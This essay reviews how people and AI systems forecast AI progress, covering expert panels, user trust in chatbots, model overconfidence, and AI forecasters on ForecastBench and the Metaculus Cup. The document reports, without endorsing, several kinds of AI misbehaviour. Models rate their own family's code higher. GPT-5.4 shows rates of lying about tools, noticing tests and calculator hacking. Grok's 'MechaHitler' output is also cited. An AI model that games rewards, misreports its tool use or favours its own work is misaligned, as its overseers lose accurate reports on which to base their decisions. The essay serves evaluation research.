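A trend line needs past results to extend, and an assessor needs a large set of marked answers. Governments ask many questions for which neither exists, such as what would happen to society if AI systems began to speed up AI research itself. Nothing like this has happened before, so there is no trend to extend. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey on this question. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how people forecast, put several hypothetical cases to eight experts and ten superforecasters.

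McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) note in *Aggregating predictions from experts* that statistical models can be accurate when they have plenty of data but may fail when data are sparse, missing or changing quickly, while experts can still make a forecast in those conditions. People can also notice that conditions have changed before any test result reflects it. A forecaster who reads that a company has tripled its computing budget can raise her estimate the same day, while a trend line fitted to test scores won't change until new scores arrive. She can also explain her reasoning, which may show which assumption was wrong if the forecast fails.

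Domain experts, superforecasters and ordinary users have different strengths as predictors. Domain experts know the subject. Superforecasters may know little about AI, but they have a record of accurate forecasts. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu) describes forecasting skill as a stable trait, though the evidence comes from geopolitics. Ordinary users seldom forecast the coming decade, but they regularly guess whether a chatbot will get something right.

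### The tournament of 2022

The best-known comparison of experts with superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

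By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Several concerned AI. For four AI benchmarks, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had placed on what actually happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
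| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each figure as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' Brier score on these four questions is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are worse than the 0.25 that anyone would have scored by saying 50% every time. A forecaster who underestimated language models in general would have missed on all four questions, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

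Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts' lead on AI disappears in the total partly because of climate technology, where everyone was too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the true amount and the experts' was 60 times. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. We can't tell from this whether the AI experts knew something the superforecasters didn't or were simply more hopeful.

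Individual participants of both kinds easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. They did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, and none that it beat the trend formula.

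This is a poor result for human judgement on questions that have a data series, but it is weak evidence about questions that have none. People are supposed to be most useful on those questions, which are also the hardest to score.

### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's next project, a monthly survey (LEAP) meant to build a longer record. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Earlier surveys of AI researchers mostly paid a flat fee or nothing, and often asked questions too vague to settle. LEAP's questions come with rules for settling them, set in advance, and its rewards are tied to proper scoring rules. LEAP also surveys the same people repeatedly.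 This matters because a group's average can change simply because different people are answering, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) points out.

The participants put some effort into the surveys. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Even so, the report misinterpreted one of the panel's most quoted results. The first version of the paper stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Online critics noticed that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert's answer to that question can differ from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose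 it if it doesn't. Her best answer to the survey is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%.

The institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists. But no correction can establish how respondents understood the question, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. A critic also objected, in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…*, that respondents had to divide their answers among three scenarios, with no option for "none of these".

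The wording is odd because nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly, so the institute planned to have the panel vote on the answer so that the forecasts could be scored. People may be able to answer questions for which no data exist, but anyone who wants to check their answers has to create the data, and doing so can change the question.

The LEAP panel's forecasts about benchmarks have so far been too cautious. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

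The forecast did underestimate progress, but by less than five years. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the forecast implied about two. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, and a lucky score like this is more likely when the record is the best of many models' attempts. The reader also noted that earlier models had together already solved three of the problems.

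The next case rests on more problems. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the length of the longest task that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

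Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. That is close to METR's long-run rate for its 50% horizon and much slower than the rate since 2024, so the typical panellist seems to have trusted the older trend or expected a slowdown. In the same survey, the median expert gave even odds that a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Even METR's slower long-run trend, extended from the Mythos figure, would reach that level in early 2027.

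A forecast about mathematics became outdated even faster. In mid-2025, the median expert on LEAP's panel expected AI systems to reach 75% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, by 2030. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). LEAP's question covered the easier tiers, so a model has almost certainly passed 75% on those four years early.

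Panellists revise their views, but only slightly. LEAP repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 stands for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months the average for experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and for superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. A panellist could reasonably defend such a small change by saying that high test scores need not have large effects on society, and the benchmark misses don't refute that argument.

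### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some people have also overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%.

The most detailed forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that takes AI from unreliable assistants to superintelligence within three years. It describes a single course of events and gives no probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

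In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The scenario had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%. AI also sped up research less than predicted, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

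The 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category. Counting all 15 numerical predictions equally gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which grew nearly on schedule. Time horizons received two grades because the curve that readers saw in 2025 contained an error. They grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace that the authors' model actually implied.

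Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own qualitative predictions and marked most of them as on pace. They had predicted that AI systems in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user prompted them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a "potential counterexample" but leave the prediction undecided because users had partly provoked the incident. An outside grader might have been stricter. Still, few forecasters have published a comparable list of numbers and then reviewed it in public. The two have since revised their dates, moving them later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

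A larger group with similar opinions did better on most benchmarks. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
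| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters expected too much on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in its tests may partly explain why. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about one in six of all 500 problems, so a score of 88% may have been almost out of reach for a model that had not seen the answers.

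Respondents were less reliable on risk. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official danger rating for one of its models on cyber attacks, 65% on autonomy, and 30% on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% each time.

The written explanations helped show why the forecasts were wrong. Many respondents had argued, apparently correctly, that models would struggle to devise truly new biological threats. But they had underestimated models' ability to help people with basic training create known threats, which OpenAI's definition also covered. On Cybench, some had not looked at the trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. Forecasters can learn from these errors, which they could not have identified from the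 gap between 62% and 82% alone.

### Who joins a panel

The AI Digest survey recruited mainly through its organisers' posts on X and their newsletter, which skewed its sample. Half the respondents expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. When respondents expected these machines to arrive had little apparent effect on the accuracy of their forecasts. Epoch AI compared those who expected them by 2030 with those who expected them later, and the later group was only slightly more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Respondents as a whole underestimated revenue by nearly half, despite being unusually bullish about AI.

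LEAP recruited more carefully and still depends on who says yes. Its organisers drew up a list of 1,640 industry professionals, of whom 57 completed a survey. For computer scientists the figures are 719 and 61. Murphy and colleagues therefore weight the answers so that the panel matches their original list of invitees in age, experience, employer and other traits. One of these traits is affiliation with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI is common. The weights barely change the results. That is reassuring about the traits the organisers recorded, but weights can't correct for one they didn't, such as a taste for forecasting or free time. (The project's funders include Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the same movement.)

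A shared mistake is probably a greater danger than an unrepresentative sample. If n forecasters each have an error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error of their average has the standard deviation

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging 300 forecasts reduces it to 0.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces it to 7.4 points, and averaging 300 reduces it only to 7.1. Once a panel has a few members, drawing on different information improves its forecast much more than adding people does.

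LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists give much the same forecasts. This kind of agreement can look like confirmation, but when experts, superforecasters and the public forecast METR's time horizon, their forecasts were within half an hour of one another and all too low.

A survey can give all its respondents the same wrong information. AI Digest told its respondents that the three companies' combined revenue was $4.7 billion a year, because its figure for OpenAI was several months old. The correct starting point was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19 billion instead of $14 billion. Both are far below the actual $30.4 billion, so the old figure explains only part of the miss. LEAP also shows its panel a baseline for each question. For the share of American working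 hours in which people use generative AI, it showed 2%. The economists who made that estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%.

### Guessing whether a chatbot will be right

Most people who predict AI do so outside any panel, when they decide whether to trust a chatbot with a question, usually based on what they have seen it do before. In 2023, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini turned this into a public test, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*. Visitors to his website read a task, state the probability that GPT-4 will solve it and then see what the model did. Carlini scores the answers with the logarithmic penalty. Because anyone can take part, the challenge works better as practice for visitors than as a measure of how well the public predicts.

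Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied the same habit more systematically in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their expectations about other questions after seeing one answered rightly or wrongly. These changes were consistent enough for software to learn to predict them. But language models don't fail in the pattern people expect. Someone who can solve a hard equation can nearly always add, and a user who assumes the same of a chatbot will trust it too much.

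As a result, people can be worse off using a better model. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of questions right and impresses people so much that they give it all 100 of their questions. A weaker model gets only the 50 questions that look safe and answers 49 of them correctly. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 10, the strong model's users end up with 90 − 100 = −10 points and the weaker model's users with 49 − 10 = 39. These numbers are invented, but Vafa and colleagues found the effect in their data. Where mistakes carried a heavy penalty, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them.

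Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024) that giving a chatbot only easy questions does not make it safe to rely on. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even on the easiest ones they made some errors, and people checking the answers could not be relied on to catch them. Older models often declined to answer, which at least warned the user, while newer ones more often gave wrong answers that sounded sensible.

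All three works concern models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated them with models from 2025 and 2026. The results could have changed in either direction. Users have had years to learn where chatbots fail, but newer models fail less often on everyday questions, so users get less practice at telling when an answer will be wrong.

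## The case for AI systems as predictors

A user who can't tell when a chatbot will be wrong could ask it how likely it is to be right. If its answers were reliable, every user could get a prediction for every task without a panel of experts or a table of past results. Language models can also forecast events unrelated to their own work, and several start-ups now sell such forecasts. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, one of the start-ups, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

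A model that forecasts elections well may still be a poor judge of its own work, so the two uses need separate evidence.

### A model's confidence in its own answer

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in answer B. For longer output, they can calculate the entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one token at each step and high when it spreads its probability over many. The other way is to ask the model how confident it is. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small and frontier models on command-line tasks. Before a model starts work, the researchers give it only the task's instructions and a request for a probability of success, and they average five replies.

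A model's own confidence can be a good predictor of its success. In data wrangling, GPT-3's confidence predicted its success slightly better than a fitted assessor did. But later training can make a model's confidence less reliable. A language model first learns to predict text under the logarithmic penalty, which rewards accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the right answer, so a model gets the most reward by always giving the most likely one. Like the linear score, this reward pushes the model towards false certainty. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 shows that the model's probabilities on exam questions were well calibrated before this later training and less so after it.

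Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found a more extreme case in a small language model that did simulated household chores, text games and online shopping. Before training, low entropy in the model's choice of words predicted success better than the confidence it stated. Training cut that entropy to about a sixth of its earlier level, and the AUROC for predicting success from it fell to 0.40 in the games and 0.43 in the shopping, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. In those two settings, the model's choice of words had become slightly more certain on attempts that failed than on attempts that succeeded.

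The same training improved the model's stated confidence, because Hathidara used a version of the Brier score to reward it. At each step, the model stated its chance of completing the whole task, and the reward depended on whether it eventually did. The AUROC of these statements rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. A formula that used only the number of steps taken and the amount the model had written had a higher AUROC on two of the three sets of tasks. With the influence of those two factors removed, the model's AUROC was 0.63 to 0.81, so it had learned something beyond them. In another experiment, with live household tasks, the trained model could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task.

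Hathidara also tried other reward rules, including an improper one, and got similar AUROCs. That doesn't make improper rules harmless, since AUROC ignores calibration.

### Agents that expect to succeed

Larger models have been badly overconfident about long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. For each attempt, they asked another copy of the same model for the chance of success, once before the work began and once when it could read the finished code:

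| Model | Actual success rate | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini's predictions before the work were even higher, averaging 99%. Always predicting 99% would have given a Brier score of 0.76 on its tasks, compared with 0.17 for always predicting 22%.

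Seeing the finished code did not help the models identify failures and may have made them worse at it, though the differences are small and could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code is falsely reassuring. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task depended on a technical detail it could not look up. After reading the code, which turned out to fail, it raised its estimate to 82%.

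Estimates during the work were no more informative. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. Prompting the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence. With GPT, the prompt lowered every estimate by about the same amount, an adjustment the user could have made without it.

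Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Stronger models have replaced all three agents in the table, but that may not solve the problem, because newer and larger models in the study were generally no better at telling likely successes from likely failures. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. The models made roughly rational decisions about which tasks to attempt, given their own estimates, but they chose badly because those estimates were too high.

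Recalibration could correct estimates that are too high, but it would not raise an AUROC of 0.55.

### How an AI forecaster works

An AI system that forecasts outside events is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that makes it do research. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes the program had started three helpers to research parts of the question and had read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. A system from Preseen, a rival, said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody can check before 2040.

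Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two other designs in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. xAI gave its Grok model a question, along with the model's usual search and programming tools, and averaged eight of its forecasts. The system built by Cassi, a start-up, breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for information on each and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning. If the result is far from the price on a prediction market (a site where people bet on events), a model reviews it. This review improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

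### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

The Forecasting Research Institute tests these systems on ForecastBench, which poses 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from data series, for example whether an inflation measure will rise by a certain date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains the benchmark in detail.

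Entrants answer different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier penalty from the forecaster's. If the price implied an 80% chance and the event happened, the market's penalty is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a penalty of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03, which is better than the market. For data questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from everyone's results. Market questions and data questions count equally toward the overall score.

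In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and predicted that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute reported probable parity in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and Cassi's system (p = 0.41), or between superforecasters and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. The extrapolation was off by only four months, a smaller error than most panels have made in forecasting AI progress.

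Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been settled. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

Two months later, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which hundreds of people and programs predict events over about four months. No AI had won it before. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. During the contest, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an AI victory at 15%.

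Luck greatly affects the results of a single contest with about fifty questions. Preseen's system finished third in the spring and was around 40th partway through the summer. The human entrants also may not be the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict comparisons. In July, Alexander estimated from Metaculus's ratings that the site's professional forecasters were still slightly ahead of the best AI systems, at 36 points to about 31.

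### Easy questions and borrowed answers

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 test worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. It also objects that half the questions rely on data series, where a machine that can look up thousands of past values has an advantage. Even some market questions do, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Few of the questions resemble the data-scarce problems that governments and companies bring to Good Judgment.

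The point about teams is fair, so ForecastBench has not shown that AI systems match superforecasters at their best. The objection to the market questions is less convincing coming from Good Judgment. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* called superforecasters' lead on those questions "striking", though it also noted that some of them were really data questions. The Metaculus Cup partly answers both complaints, since it used current questions and let people revise their forecasts.

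A more serious worry is that the systems copy market prices. ForecastBench gives its entrants the market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entrants with the market price and, after allowing for the number of tests, found that 442 did worse and none reliably did better.

Dominus describes this as the price the entrants were shown, which makes them look a little worse than they were. The prompt gives a price from ten days before the deadline, but ForecastBench scores forecasts against the price on the deadline, which is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 versus 0.084). Some of the 442 may have matched the older price, but three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying it.

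Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Others had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, and each result, taken alone, would be unlikely to arise by chance. So the best AI system and the best people probably both add a little to the information in market prices. This supports the view that they predict about equally well, because the superforecasters saw the prices too.

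Weaker systems got nearly all their forecasting skill on market questions from the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price. These models couldn't search the web, so the figures understate what a full forecasting system can do alone. But they matter for anyone who wants forecasts of a new AI model's behaviour, because there is seldom a market price to copy.

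### Answers from the future

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test their systems on past questions. They can give a program only the information available at the time, see what it would have predicted, change the program and try again. Human forecasters can't retry a question this way because they can't forget the outcome once they know it.

When an AI system is tested on questions whose answers are already known, those answers can leak. The model may have seen them in training, or its search tool may return a page edited after the event. If a forecaster that would score 0.101 without leaks finds the answer to one question in five, its score improves to 0.081. That difference equals the entire gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed results statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' eight months before the institute did, but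 its questions already had known answers. ForecastBench's regular rounds and the Metaculus Cup avoid the problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due.

Neither contest provides much evidence of how well AI systems answer conditional questions, such as how often a model would misbehave if its developer removed a safeguard. Anyone deciding whether to remove the safeguard needs this kind of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. They are also using a computer strategy game, in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

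### Forecasting AI itself

Nobody appears to have published a live comparison of AI forecasters and superforecasters on questions about AI alone, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. His example is a forecast, made in the summer of 2026, of a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. When he asked the institute's researchers whether one could tell an AI forecaster to assume fast progress, they said that it then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

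*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances, about a quarter of them in AI. The models were asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date. For events after their training data ended, they were right about 45% to 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. In one example, they were given the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, which was 79.6% in April 2026, and had to predict when it would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than every model predicted.

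The models' predicted dates were late partly because of how Wu and colleagues selected the advances. They included only advances that had already happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for later dates was bound to look late. The models also predicted dates in AI better than dates in most other fields, with an average score equal to that of a forecast off by about seven months.

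People who read the same evidence as GPT-4o predicted much better than it did on 100 AI-related events. They were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The people took part after many of the events had occurred, though they were told to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how people would do against the winner of the Metaculus Cup.

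Models may be more useful for predicting experiments, where they can learn from many similar cases. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used records of more than 2,600 experiments on training and running AI models. When the predicting model could draw on lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation between its ranking of new experiments and the true ranking rose by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Across 13 language models, adding these lessons could help more than switching to another model or allowing more time to reason. If that holds generally, a developer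 with private records of its experiments will get better forecasts from a language model than an outsider using the same model.

### Whose model makes the forecast

The company that trained an AI forecaster may have a great deal at stake in its predictions, even though the forecaster itself owns no shares and has no job to lose. When Bastani and colleagues described Cassi's system, it ran on two OpenAI models. If someone had used it to predict whether OpenAI's next model would be safe to release, the forecast would have come from OpenAI's own products. The same conflict would arise if the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, which are also at parity on ForecastBench, were used to judge the models those companies sell.

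A model may also favour its own work. Kaddour and colleagues had models assess code from their own family and from others, and GPT's estimates were 23 percentage points higher for its own. Gemini showed the opposite bias, rating GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's estimates of its own code.

Using a rival company's model as the predictor removes the direct conflict of interest but not the shared errors. Before the coding tasks began, the three models in that experiment predicted whether an attempt would succeed. They agreed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct, so a second opinion from another company's model would usually have confirmed the mistake.

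Outside evaluators could at least run their forecasts on a model that its maker can't alter afterwards. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 forecasting questions, and the model narrowly beat every frontier model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the running cost. Anyone can keep a copy of such a model and rerun its old forecasts, although the company that first trained it chose its original training data.

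## Whether inside access outweighs an interest in the answer

The people who know most about an AI model usually have a stake in what others believe about it. Anyone who needs a prediction has to judge whether an insider's stake or an outsider's ignorance will distort it more.

Defenders of the developers can argue that a forecaster with a stake in the answer may still be the most accurate one, and that readers who know about the stake can correct for it. Critics can reply that nobody knows how much to correct, especially on questions whose answers come late or never. Both arguments are about the size and direction of errors, which researchers can measure if they have enough forecasts.

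### Bias and accuracy

A forecaster's signed error on a question is the forecast minus the outcome, and the forecaster's bias is the average of these errors over many questions. Unlike the Brier score, bias shows whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

Suppose a developer and an outside group both forecast how often a new model will fail in four uses:

| Use | Developer's forecast | Outsiders' forecast | Actual failure rate |
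|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Customer service | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Translation | 1% | 9% | 4% |
| Medical questions | 10% | 6% | 12% |

The developer's errors are −3, −2, −3 and −2 percentage points, so its bias is −2.5 points. The minus sign means that the forecasts make the model look more reliable than it is. The outsiders' errors are +6, −5, +5 and −6 points, which average zero. They are unbiased, but their forecasts are much further from the truth. A standard formula separates the two faults:

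average squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

The developer's mean squared error is 6.5, of which 6.25 comes from bias and 0.25 from variance. The outsiders' is 30.5, all of it from variance. A reader who adds 2.5 points to each of the developer's forecasts reduces its squared error to 0.25. Adding a constant to the outsiders' forecasts would not help, because their errors average zero. Even without the correction, the developer's forecasts would remain more accurate than the outsiders' unless their bias exceeded 5.5 points.

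Readers can correct for a company's bias only if the bias is steady. A company has more reason to slant a forecast when a launch depends on it, so readers who had learned its bias from routine forecasts would correct too little. A company that expects the correction can also slant its forecasts further to cancel it.

Readers also need enough past forecasts to estimate the bias. If the errors of n independent forecasts have a standard deviation s, their average has a standard error of s/√n. If s is 6 points, readers need 36 forecasts to reduce the standard error to 1 point, which is just enough to distinguish a bias of 2 points from chance. Independent forecasts accumulate slowly, because developers release only a few major models a year and forecasts about the same model tend to have correlated errors.

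A forecasting error in the developer's favour doesn't prove that the developer's interest caused it. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 made the model look better than it was. They were too low by an average of 59 cases per 100,000 replies across four categories: lying about tools, signs of noticing a test, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. But copying the previous model's rates, which involves no wishful thinking, would have been too low by 53. Fabricated facts account for most of OpenAI's average, and these are only four of the 20 categories. Panels of outside forecasters have also underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks, with no obvious interest in doing so.

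### The parts of independence

People call an evaluator independent for several different reasons, and an evaluator can be independent in one respect while depending heavily on the company in another. Contracts and public records can answer most of these questions:

- Who pays the evaluator, and does the amount or the next contract depend on the findings?
- Who chooses the evaluator and can replace it?
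- Who decides what to predict or test, and under what conditions?
- Which models, records and employees can the evaluator consult, and for how long?
- Who can delay, cut or stop a report?
- Where did the evaluator's staff work before, where do they go next, and do they own shares in the company?

Access affects a predictor's independence as well as its competence, because the company that grants it can also withdraw it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

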